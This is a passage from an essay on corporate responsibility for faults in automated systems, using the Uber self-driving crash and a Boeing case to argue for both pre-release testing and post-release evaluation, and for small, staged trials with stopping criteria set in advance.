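The two accidents do little to support the argument that failures appear only in use, because Uber knew that people crossed the road outside crosswalks and Boeing knew how its test pilot had responded. When a company knows of a fault that could kill, and can correct it or keep the system out of the situations where it occurs, the critics have the stronger case. For faults that nobody has found, a company needs both testing before release and evaluation afterwards, because neither will find them all.

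It is unclear how often companies misuse this second argument. Accidents reveal cases where relying on operators failed, but the many times an operator prevented harm leave little trace. There is also no public count of the systems that companies would have redesigned if they could not have relied on training and warnings.

A company can limit the harm while it learns by starting with a small trial. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before the crash. A small trial still won't reveal a rare fault, so a company has to keep measuring as it expands and decide in advance which results would make it stop.
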